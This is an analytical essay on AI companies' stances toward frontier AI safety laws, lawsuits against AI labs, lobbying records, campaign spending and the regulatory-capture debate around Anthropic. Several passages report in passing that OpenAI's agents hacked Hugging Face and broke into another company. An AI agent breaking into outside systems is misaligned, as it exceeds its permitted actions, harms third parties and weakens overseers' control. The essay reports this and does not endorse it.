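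HB 286 closely resembled California's SB 53. Both bills required large developers to publish safety plans, report incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. Legislators in both states could read the same warnings, so the warnings can't explain why only California passed its bill. Amodei had published his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* only weeks before the White House sent its letter about HB 286. The more likely explanation is that letter, combined with a Republican majority that had reason to listen to a Republican president.

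This is only one case, and the two bills were not identical. HB 286 contained the child protection plan, which may have brought it more opponents or more supporters. State senators may also have had their own objections that the White House merely confirmed. Still, the letter went to the leader of the chamber where the bill died, which is more specific evidence than timing alone.

SB 1047 and SB 53 are another useful comparison because they had the same state, sponsor and governor. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which required audits and banned risky releases, and a year later signed SB 53, which relied on disclosure. Executives had been warning of catastrophe before both decisions. These comparisons can't rule out that the warnings helped put frontier AI on the agenda in all of these states, but the warnings did not determine which bills survived. That depended more on the strength of the bill and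 the politics of the people who had to approve it.

Opposing the White House does not seem to have hurt Fiefia. In June 2026 he beat a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, though voters may have had other reasons for choosing him. That month he and 202 other state lawmakers from 42 states also signed a letter opposing a proposed three-year federal freeze on state AI laws.

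The state laws also face a threat in court. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that it violates the company's right to free speech. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, legal experts worry that an appeals court ruling could undermine disclosure laws across the country. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be vulnerable because they depend on making companies publish information. In The National Law Review's view, however, Congress has become less likely to override the states since Democrats won both houses in November 2026.

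### The same words in court

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, seeking a restriction that no legislature had passed. The four non-profits want an immediate order banning each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026).

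The suit relies on California's unfair competition law, which lets plaintiffs sue over business practices that break other laws or public policies. The non-profits argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's computer systems. They say this has harmed them directly because they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers, according to Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks*.

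The complaint refers to comments by Amodei and Musk about AI's potential to destroy civilisation and accuses the companies of assigning "terrifying and intolerably high odds" to disaster, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reports that the non-profits also point to Amodei's 25 percent estimate and to Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. They also cite Anthropic's warning to investors, in a filing of 10 November, two days before the complaint, that insurers might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

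These quotations serve some of the same purposes in a lawsuit as in a legislature. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, used them much as Bores did, saying that executives had warned of catastrophe for years "yet they keep racing". In a lawsuit, they can also serve as evidence of what the companies knew. "Defendants know there is no reliable method to control their AI systems," the complaint says, and a company that knowingly creates a danger is usually in a worse legal position than one that does so by accident.

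Plaintiffs don't have to show that a warning was a statement against interest, because American courts generally allow one side to use the other side's own statements as evidence, whether or not they were damaging at the time. The companies' lawyers can still dispute what the statements prove. Amodei's 25 percent was an estimate for AI as a whole, so it doesn't show that the next version of Claude is a public nuisance. Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, so he can't have been speaking for it.

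Altman's remark had appeared in earlier suits. A proposed class action in 2023 over OpenAI's use of personal data quoted it to show the company's alleged disregard for catastrophic risk, and asked for a temporary freeze on its products, according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices*. In 2025 a Hawaii resident sued to keep ChatGPT out of the state until OpenAI could demonstrate the safety measures it had called for. In Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, he admitted that Altman was probably joking in 2015 but noted that Altman had signed the extinction statement eight years later. He wrote that he was asking only that OpenAI follow standards it had "publicly endorsed", much as Wiener and Bores had said of their bills.

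State officials have also gone to court. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 over harm to children and other users, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. They want financial penalties and an order barring the company from building self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the AI shares human values. These suits began with claims about what ChatGPT had told users, so they don't depend on the executives' predictions.

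If judges accept the executives' warnings as evidence of knowledge, making such warnings will carry legal risk. That would make them more believable, but the companies' lawyers would also try harder to prevent them, which could leave legislators with fewer to quote. The National Law Review is already advising AI companies to make sure that public statements about their safety practices are accurate and match internal records.

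A judge may also decline to rule on the danger. OpenAI argued in the Hawaii case that regulating AI is a "political question" for Congress and the president.

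## Support for regulation in principle and positions on actual bills

OpenAI argued in the Hawaii case that regulating AI was a question for Congress and the president. It had told California much the same thing in August 2024, when the legislature was about to pass SB 1047. A year before that, Altman and Amodei had both asked the US Senate for binding rules. Once legislators began drafting such rules, the companies had to take positions on bills they hadn't written. Those positions are more informative than a request at a hearing, because a bill can become law.

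| Company | Bill or proposal | Date | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SB 1047 (California) | August 2024 | Opposed |
| OpenAI | Federal override of state laws on frontier models | March 2025 | Requested |
| OpenAI | Government approval before release | May 2025 | Opposed |
| OpenAI | SB 53 (California) | 2025 | Lobbied against |
| OpenAI | Additions to SB 53 | August 2026 | Requested |
| OpenAI | Mandatory national safety rules | September 2026 | Requested |
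| Anthropic | SB 1047, before amendment | July 2024 | Would support only if amended |
| Anthropic | SB 1047, after amendment | August 2024 | Benefits "likely outweigh" costs |
| Anthropic | Ten-year ban on state AI laws | June 2025 | Opposed |
| Anthropic | SB 53 | September 2025 | Endorsed |
| Anthropic | RAISE Act (New York), SB 315 (Illinois) | By June 2026 | Supported |
| Anthropic | Mandatory testing, with power to block release | June 2026 | Proposed |
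| Google | SB 1047 | 2024 | Raised concerns |
| Google | Federal override of state AI laws | 2025 | Requested |
| xAI | SB 1047 | August 2024 | Musk supported it |

### SB 1047

In a letter to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) wrote that it did not support SB 1047 "in its current form". It agreed that the danger of catastrophe was real and that private companies lacked adequate incentives to manage it. Its main objection was to "pre-harm enforcement", which would have let the state sue a developer over an inadequate safety plan before anyone had been hurt. Anthropic thought officials would probably misjudge which precautions worked, because the field was so new. Its own leaders had spent months writing a safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

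Anthropic proposed to rely on deterrence instead:

- Companies training models that cost more than $100 million would have to publish a safety plan, but could decide what went into it.
- Before any harm occurred, the state could act mainly against companies that failed to publish or follow a plan, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe.
- After a catastrophe, a company would share liability if its plan had fallen short of good practice and this had contributed to the harm.

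It also wanted to drop the bill's proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and to give companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report safety incidents.

Deterrence works badly for the worst dangers. A company whose model killed a million people would go bankrupt long before it had compensated the victims' families, and nobody could sue after human extinction. Amodei had also told the Senate a year earlier that new models should have to pass rigorous safety tests before release, but when a state was close to enforcing safety standards, his company proposed that developers set their own.

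Legislators accepted many of the changes, dropping the Frontier Model Division and narrowing pre-harm enforcement, but they kept compulsory audits and the 72-hour deadline. In Anthropic's (2024) letter to Governor Newsom of 21 August, Amodei described the result as halfway between the original bill and the one Anthropic had wanted. He thought its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but he wasn't certain and didn't ask Newsom to sign it. He still worried that the attorney general could seek court orders before any harm had occurred, which he called a "vector for overreach". He also warned that serious misuse might be possible in one to three years, and he doubted that Congress would act in time.

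OpenAI sent its letter opposing the bill the same day. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that biological and nuclear threats were matters of national security, that federal agencies had the necessary expertise, and that state laws would drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Wiener was largely right. Kwon mentioned the safety plans and the attorney general's powers, but he objected that California would be in charge of them.

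To show that it favoured federal action, OpenAI listed three bills in Congress that it supported. OpenAI said that one would give congressional backing to the federal AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research resources, and the third would fund AI education. None of them would have stopped OpenAI from releasing a model, although Altman had told senators in May 2023 that a federal agency should be able to put a company out of business.

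The next day, two former OpenAI employees, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), wrote in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers* that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They thought OpenAI had already promised to do most of what the bill required. In response to Kwon's other points, they wrote that companies couldn't escape the law by leaving California, because it would apply to anyone doing business there, and that Congress could override the state by passing its own law. They disliked some of Anthropic's amendments, but contrasted its specific requests with what they called OpenAI's fearmongering and excuses.

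Both men had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI, so they were not neutral. They were also a little unfair to Altman, who had asked for a federal agency, not state ones. A company can want strict national rules and still oppose a state bill. But if that was OpenAI's reason, it should have asked for strict rules at its next chance to advise the federal government.

Musk, by contrast, wrote that California "should probably pass" the bill, though he called it a "tough call" that would upset some people (Fortune, 2024). The bill could have bound his own company, xAI, so his support might have gone against his interests. He was also suing OpenAI at the time and may have welcomed the chance to disagree with it. Google and Meta raised concerns in letters to Wiener, according to ThePrint. Hassabis, who leads Google's AI lab, had signed the extinction statement the year before, but Google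 did not welcome the bill as a response to it.

### OpenAI's requests to the Trump administration

When the Trump administration invited suggestions for a national AI plan in March 2025, Lehane (2025), OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed that companies work with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis". Federal agencies would help them test their models and give them classified intelligence about threats. In return for taking part, companies would get relief from state regulations "that focus on frontier model security". He gave SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed, as an example.

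Kwon's letter had left states free to regulate biased hiring software and deepfakes. So the state laws that OpenAI most specifically asked to escape in 2025 were those meant to prevent the disasters Altman had warned about. The framework that would replace them required no licence or testing. TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* reports that Google also wanted federal policy to override state AI laws.

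When Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, he told the Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous" (Tech Brew, 2025). Two years earlier, a licensing agency had been his "number one" recommendation, according to GigaLaw's *OpenAI's CEO Reverses Course, Calls AI Regulation 'Disastrous'*. Marcus (2025), who sat next to Altman in 2023 and heard him describe government intervention as "critical", called the change an about-face in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*. The 2025 hearing was about competition with China, and Fortune (2025) described the senators as largely friendly and deferential. The heads of AMD and CoreWeave and the president of Microsoft testified beside Altman, and Lima-Strong (2025) writes in *Transcript* that all four urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach.

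The licences Altman proposed in 2023 were meant for systems approaching artificial general intelligence. The models of May 2025 arguably fell short of that, but eight weeks before the hearing OpenAI had written in its submission to the White House that the American AI industry was approaching artificial general intelligence, so by the company's own account the time for licences was near.

### The ten-year ban on state laws

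On 22 May 2025, the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that included the Republican plan for a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The ban went well beyond what OpenAI had requested in March, because it would have covered laws on hiring software and deepfakes as well as frontier models.

Amodei opposed the ban in the *New York Times* on 5 June, arguing that AI was changing too fast for a ten-year freeze. He proposed a national standard requiring frontier developers to disclose how they test their models and reduce their risks, which could in time replace state laws. His position broke with much of the industry. Four days later, the US Chamber of Commerce published a letter supporting the ban on behalf of hundreds of businesses.

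Senate Republicans tried to save the ban by tying it to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn then negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who led the effort, but withdrew her support because she thought it would still let technology companies exploit children, musicians and conservatives. After the compromise failed, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban, with Thom Tillis of North Carolina casting the only vote to keep it.

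The lopsided vote overstates senators' opposition to the ban, because many Republicans gave up on it only when it was certain to fail. The vote is also poor evidence that Amodei's warnings mattered. Blackburn's reasons had nothing to do with catastrophe, and governors and attorneys general of both parties were defending their own powers. Amodei's article came early enough to have influenced senators, but so many others were arguing against the ban that the timing is weak evidence that it did.

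The companies next divided over SB 53. In August 2025 OpenAI urged Newsom to follow consistent federal guidelines, presenting this as the position Altman had taken before the Senate. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. SB 53 closely resembled what Anthropic had wanted from SB 1047, since it let developers largely decide what went into their safety plans and generally gave them 15 days to report an incident.

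### Stronger requests in 2026

By the following summer Amodei wanted much more. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 essay, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators can keep on the ground. He called for:

- compulsory testing, by a qualified third party, of models above a compute threshold
- tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse
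- government power to block or reverse the release of a model with unacceptable risks, and safeguards against political favouritism in using that power
- strong security for models, and prompt reports of serious incidents

He thought the evidence had changed because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had shown that AI now posed a real danger to banks, infrastructure and national security, and he expected biological risks to follow. Rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have missed the dangers that mattered. He said that companies writing a fixed list of safety requirements for future models could easily spend 95 percent of their effort on the ones that matter least. Anthropic could revise its own policy when this happened, but a legislature would find it much harder to amend a law.

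In August 2024 Amodei had worried about letting California's attorney general go to court before any harm occurred. Now he wanted the government to be able to stop a release. The change is large, but he had allowed for it in his letter to Newsom, which said that more prescriptive rules might make sense in "as little as 2-3 years". He called for them 22 months later. His July 2023 request for compulsory tests is harder to reconcile with either position, because he made it when the evidence was weaker than during the debate over SB 1047.

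OpenAI also changed course on 21 August 2026, two years to the day after its letter opposing SB 1047, when its global affairs team asked California to strengthen SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the law to make developers monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and evaluation, and to require stricter cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI's own agents had hacked Hugging Face the month before. The company said that similar safeguards had already caused it "great cost and delays", so it knew the requirements would be expensive, though smaller competitors might find the cost harder to bear.

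In September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. By then, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic had expressed support for independent watchdogs that could assess how developers build their models, according to WBOI's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026). The companies still disagreed about what Congress should pass. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, describe OpenAI as the strongest supporter of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself. According to Bores, OpenAI was still fighting mandatory audits in the states.

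### Whether a weak rule displaces a strong one

Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025), in *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, reject the idea that any support for regulation counts in a company's favour, a standard by which Anthropic's record looks better than OpenAI's. The three work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, and were responding to Amodei's article against the ten-year ban. They welcomed his opposition to the ban but feared what he proposed in its place. They argued that a mild law lets companies claim they are being regulated and makes anyone who wants more look unreasonable. A mild federal law that also stops states from going further, they argued, could be as harmful as having no law at all.

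Brennan and colleagues cite facial recognition as a precedent. In 2019 campaigners were demanding bans on its use in sensitive areas such as policing, and several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and began to advertise their support for it. Washington state later passed a law that Microsoft backed. Brennan and colleagues describe its provisions as optional audits and consultation, far weaker than the ban on police use that many campaigners wanted. But they don't show that Washington would have passed a ban if Microsoft had stayed out of the debate, and the state might have passed no law at all.

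Amodei's essay contains a reply, although he doesn't mention them. He wrote that measures such as disclosure laws and limits on chip exports were "not enough", but "they have felt like all that was possible". Most policymakers, in his view, still saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology. He argued that disclosure would at least produce evidence about the risks, which legislators could later use to write better-targeted laws.

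Events in the states mostly support him. In 2026, Illinois passed a law requiring outside auditors, with Anthropic's support, and California passed an auditing law a year after its disclosure law. Legislators were not so satisfied with SB 53 and the RAISE Act that they stopped regulating AI. But states can pass further laws whenever they like. If a federal law overrode theirs, they could not add to a weak standard, and Congress might take many years to improve it. The AI Now argument is therefore much stronger against the federal standard Amodei proposed in 2025 than against SB 53.

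Which laws were possible also depended partly on the companies. SB 1047, which required audits and banned unreasonably risky releases, passed both houses and needed only Newsom's signature. OpenAI opposed it, Google and Meta raised concerns, and Anthropic gave it guarded approval after getting legislators to remove some of the bill's enforcement powers. Newsom vetoed it despite those concessions. If all four companies had asked him to sign, a stronger law than SB 53 might have been possible a year earlier, though he might have vetoed the bill anyway.

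### Campaign money

People connected with the companies have also spent heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group supports one set of national rules instead of separate state laws, and it chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target. Brockman and his wife, Anna, also gave $25 million in 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting President Trump.

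On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead the effort. Amodei thanked Carson, among others, for comments on drafts of his June essay. Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing and a policy framework on lost jobs with that essay, and promised "substantial financial backing" for both.

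Donations cost money, unlike speeches, and show which outcome the donor prefers. Anthropic's gift makes its support for regulation more believable, though $20 million was a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions. Brockman's donations are less clear as evidence about OpenAI, because he and his wife gave as individuals. Still, when he and Altman wrote in November 2026 that people must stay in control of AI, Brockman had already helped fund a campaign against the author of one of the few laws written for that purpose.

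### Explaining the gap

Saunders and Kokotajlo doubted that OpenAI was acting in good faith. The simplest version of their charge is that Altman asked for licences in 2023 because he knew Congress wouldn't create them, but nothing on record proves this. Altman had feared AI since before OpenAI existed, and someone who sincerely fears a technology may still trust his own company to handle it better than a regulator would. His record on legislation is better evidence of which limits he would accept than of how dangerous he thinks AI is.

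Anthropic's conduct on SB 1047 fits a real objection to the draft reasonably well. The company named the clauses it disliked, offered replacements, and became more favourable when legislators adopted some of them. The same explanation fails for OpenAI. It objected that states shouldn't regulate frontier models, but seven months later it advised the federal government to adopt a voluntary scheme.

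Competition with China is a major theme of OpenAI's submission. Lehane argued that American states could enforce their laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones, and that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released an impressive model that January, which may well have made Altman more worried about requiring approval before release. But Amodei fears China at least as much, and he supported state laws and stricter limits on chip exports at the same time. Competition among American companies is also not a good reason to oppose a law that binds all of them, unless a company expects the law to burden it more than its competitors.

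Pressure from investors may also have played a part. Obsolete partly attributed the founders' softer tone to it, though it suggested that fear of regulation may have mattered most. Both explanations fit OpenAI in 2024 and 2025. But Anthropic also needed billions from investors in those years, so the need for money can't by itself explain why the two companies disagreed.

The change of president, which many people cite, can explain Altman's May 2025 testimony but not OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 in August 2024, when Joe Biden was still president. Zvi, in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, guesses that Altman was mainly representing his business at the hearing and fitting in with the mood, which had turned from restraining AI to building it. The change of president is also a poor explanation for Altman's position in 2026. When he joined the calls for more oversight that September, Trump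 was leading the opposition to them, according to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026). By then OpenAI had a more pressing problem because its agents had broken into another company.

Timing seems to have affected both OpenAI's and Anthropic's positions, though no single motive explains both. Altman and Amodei made their strictest requests in 2023, when no legislature was close to enacting them. When California came close to enacting SB 1047 in 2024, OpenAI opposed the bill and Anthropic worked to soften it. Anthropic then endorsed SB 53, which required little that the company wasn't already doing. Two exceptions are Anthropic's support for the Illinois auditing law and Musk's support for SB 1047, which he announced two days before the bill's final vote in the Assembly.

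## The charge of regulatory capture

Some critics have a simpler explanation for Anthropic's support of regulation: it wants laws that smaller competitors can't afford to obey. This is the charge of regulatory capture, and it runs roughly like this:

- Safety rules impose fixed costs, such as testing, audits and legal advice, which are much the same for a small company as for a large one.
- Large companies can bear these costs more easily.
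- The leaders of large AI companies warn of catastrophe and call for safety rules.
- Their warnings are therefore a way to shut out rivals.

The first three statements are often true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. A company can profit from a rule that its leaders want for other reasons, just as a doctor who believes in vaccination may earn money by vaccinating people.

Critics also tend to conflate claims about motives with claims about effects. If a bill would drive small developers out of business, legislators have a reason to amend or reject it even if Amodei is completely sincere. They can check the bill's effects, though not his motives, by reading it.

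### How regulation can help the regulated

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and get it designed for their own benefit. Governments can help companies in ways that companies can't easily manage themselves, such as by fixing prices and keeping out newcomers. Stigler pointed out that the board regulating US airlines had not allowed any new trunk carrier to start up since 1938. Companies often win such favorable rules because each has a lot at stake, while the cost to any one customer is too small to be worth fighting.

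President Trump asked in September 2026 when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that Stigler had addressed this question 50 years earlier, arguing that industries seek the kind of regulation that helps them.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how moral campaigners can help businesses get regulation that benefits them. Baptists supported laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they disapproved of drinking. Bootleggers gained from the same laws because their legal competitors had to shut for the day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for something that also suited the bootleggers. Yandle's explanation doesn't require anyone to lie, and it doesn't settle whether Sunday closing was a good idea. An AI company might play both parts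 if its chief executive fears a catastrophe and its shareholders would gain from the rules he proposes.

Salop and Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs if the measure raises its competitors' costs by more. The competitors then charge more or sell less, and the company can raise its prices by more than the measure cost it. An executive who asks for expensive rules may therefore not be speaking against his company's interests. OpenAI's request for costly additions to SB 53 in August 2026 may be an example.

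### One rule and two sizes of company

A hypothetical example shows when a large company would gain from regulation. Suppose a safety law costs each company it covers $20 million a year. One large developer has revenue of $10 billion, ten small ones have $50 million each, and all of them keep 10 percent of revenue as profit.

The law costs each developer $20 million. That is 0.2 percent of the large developer's revenue and 2 percent of its $1 billion profit. It is 40 percent of each small developer's revenue and turns a $5 million profit into a $15 million loss, so all ten small developers close. If their customers move to the large developer, it gains $500 million in revenue and $50 million in profit, leaving it $30 million better off after paying for compliance.

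That result depends on how much business the small companies had. With only one small rival, the large developer would pay $20 million to gain $5 million in profit, so it would lose money on the law. The developer would need more than four such rivals to profit, unless their disappearance also let it raise its prices.

Thresholds change the result more. Suppose the large developer trains its models with 10^27 operations and the small ones use 3 × 10^25.

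| The law covers | Each small developer pays | Change in the large developer's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Every developer | $20 million | +$30 million |
| Models above 10^25 operations | $20 million | +$30 million |
| Models above 10^26 operations | Nothing | −$20 million |
| Models above 10^25 operations, from companies with revenue above $500 million | Nothing | −$20 million |

Under the last two versions, the large developer pays a cost that its rivals don't, so it has no commercial reason to want the law. But a threshold can still protect it from medium-sized companies. A developer making $50 million in profit would lose 40 percent of it as soon as its revenue passed $500 million. To avoid that, some companies might stay below the threshold or sell themselves to a bigger one.

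### Sacks against Anthropic

Critics on the left popularized the charge, according to Obsolete, and the Republican senators Ted Cruz and JD Vance had taken it up by late 2024. Its best-known advocate since then has been David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

In an October 2025 essay, Jack Clark of Anthropic called AI a "real and mysterious creature". Sacks replied on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups. Two weeks earlier, Governor Newsom had signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed.

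Amodei replied a week later with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reports that he stressed the company's common ground with the administration and wrote that managing AI's effects should be "a matter of policy over politics".

In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) judged from his years of covering companies that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". He saw a real disagreement about what the technology is. This is one reporter's impression, but it is consistent with Amodei's early warnings, and Sacks has offered little evidence about motives.

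Sacks's quarrel with Anthropic in July 2026 was less about catastrophe. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the trained parameters, which anyone can download and modify. Some American start-ups build products on Chinese open-weight models. Sacks said that labelling these models as tainted by stolen intellectual property would "put a dagger through the heart" of American open-source AI, and that Anthropic didn't want the competition (ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026)). Such labelling fits Stigler's idea of capture better than a safety test does, because discouraging the use of a rival's product helps Anthropic directly, whether or not the complaint about theft has merit.

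### The "DMV for AI"

In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal for a new standards body that Demis Hassabis and his team have been developing. Hassabis stepped down that year as chief executive of Google DeepMind to concentrate on AI governance. Gabriela Ramos, who formerly led UNESCO's work on AI ethics, describes the body as a public-private partnership that would set safety standards.

The plan's supporters compared it to FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Sacks said the comparison was a "total fig leaf" for a new regulator that would report to the government and approve models before release, according to Freedom Bunker, a website that takes his side. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He named Hassabis and Amodei as backers, and said the plan repackaged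 Amodei's wish for an agency like those that approve drugs and aircraft. He predicted that models would wait in a queue, China would win, and the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

Amodei had used the aviation regulator as a model in June. But a slow queue is a different complaint from capture. If only the most powerful models had to wait, the delay would hurt Anthropic, OpenAI and Google most, and smaller developers would have time to catch up. A queue would protect the leaders only if smaller developers had to join it too. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) explains that by capture Sacks means rules so strict that only Anthropic could easily comply. It also points out that many industries thrive under safety regulation.

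Sacks objects to the proposed body because he sees it as a government agency presented as self-regulation. Ramos thinks AI companies would have too much influence over how it was run, financed and organised for it to provide real oversight, and she wants an independent public institution instead. Which of them is right would depend on who appointed the body's leaders, who paid for it, and whether its decisions were binding.

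### The dispute over 10^25

On 17 October 2026 Sacks posted that an "Anthropic-written" safety bill was circulating in Congress. The bill classed models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, a threshold he said would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He granted that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

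Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei published another essay calling for legislation. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) explains that the leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25. California and New York had set their thresholds at 10^26. OhmyNews' *다리오 아모데이의 AI 속도조절론, 속내는 경쟁자 죽이기?*, a Korean article sympathetic to his charge of regulatory capture, quotes his argument that a start-up that adapts an open-weight model trained with 10^25 operations "presumably inherits the full weight of the regime".

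This is Sacks's best argument, because it concerns the terms of a law and doesn't depend on what Amodei privately wants. But the rules that Anthropic (2026) published in June covered only developers that trained models above 10^25 operations and also either earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a modest research budget would be exempt however large its model was. *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, an earlier Anthropic proposal, suggested a revenue cutoff of only about $100 million, so the later figure exempts more companies.

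Sacks's published complaints mention the compute threshold but not the financial one. If the draft in Congress dropped the financial threshold, he has found a serious gap between what Anthropic says in public and what it asks for in private. If the draft kept it, his claim about start-ups is mostly wrong. Even the June version applies to companies that "develop" such models without specifying whether a company develops a model when it gives extra training to someone else's, which could matter to a fast-growing start-up with high revenue.

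Amodei denied that his proposals would hamper smaller companies. "This has never been our intent," he wrote in a passage reproduced, with Sacks's reply, by the conservative website Hot Air. Arguing about intent is less useful than amending one definition, which would largely settle the matter. Congress could adopt California's threshold of 10^26 operations or write the revenue condition into the bill.

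### The cartel argument

Amodei's September essay gave the critics a second argument. In it, he asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies could hold "certain kinds of safety conversations" about slowing down. Sacks told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

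The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* developed the argument in October, starting with the companies' finances. Each developer spends enormous sums on training because it fears that a rival will overtake it. If all of them slowed together, they could spend less and keep their positions. OpenAI and xAI were losing money, so they would welcome lower spending. New rules would also keep out challengers, particularly those with open-weight models.

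The article compares this with a plan proposed during the Great Depression by Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, who wanted the government to let companies organise trade associations that would hold up prices. His plan covered only companies with at least 50 employees, a limit the article likens to Amodei's focus on "frontier" companies. Swope's ideas influenced the National Recovery Administration, under which whole industries agreed on codes of competition.

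The September rise in the shares of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta fits the point about saving money. But Amodei's plan differs from a typical cartel, which limits what its members sell in order to raise prices. Companies could still undercut one another on the models they already had, while limiting competition to build better ones. That can also harm customers, who would wait longer for improvements, yet anyone who wants slower development has to ask for it. The argument therefore shows that a slowdown could be profitable, but not that it would be a mistake.

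Sacks's own advice was that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was for the companies "to agree not to build it". But an agreement among competitors not to build a product can also raise antitrust concerns. He may be right that no antitrust waiver is necessary, but the request for one is weak evidence of bad faith.

### The evaluators' ties to Anthropic

Sacks and The American Conservative also doubt that the people who would check the companies are independent.

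The first concerns METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and investigated the attack on Hugging Face. The magazine states that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy disclosed the couple's engagement in 2017, when it announced a grant to OpenAI, where Dario Amodei then worked. However, the magazine gives no amount or date for METR's funding from Open Philanthropy, and it reports METR's statement that it takes no money from AI companies.

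If the funding claim is correct, METR received money from a charity whose co-founder later joined Anthropic. That would be a reason for METR to publish its donors and for someone else to check its work, but it wouldn't show that Anthropic controls METR's findings. Bias would be most worrying where METR compares Anthropic with its competitors, and METR's best-known investigation was of one of them, OpenAI. The critics would have a stronger case if they could point to an error in that investigation, or to similar conduct at Anthropic that METR had treated more gently.

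The second claim is that Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. If that figure is right, it is the more serious tie, because an evaluator with so much to lose has an obvious reason to please its client. Anthropic recognised this problem in its own June proposals, which would bar evaluators with a financial interest in the developer and suggest paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them to developers at random. A contract of this size with a single developer falls well short of those proposals.

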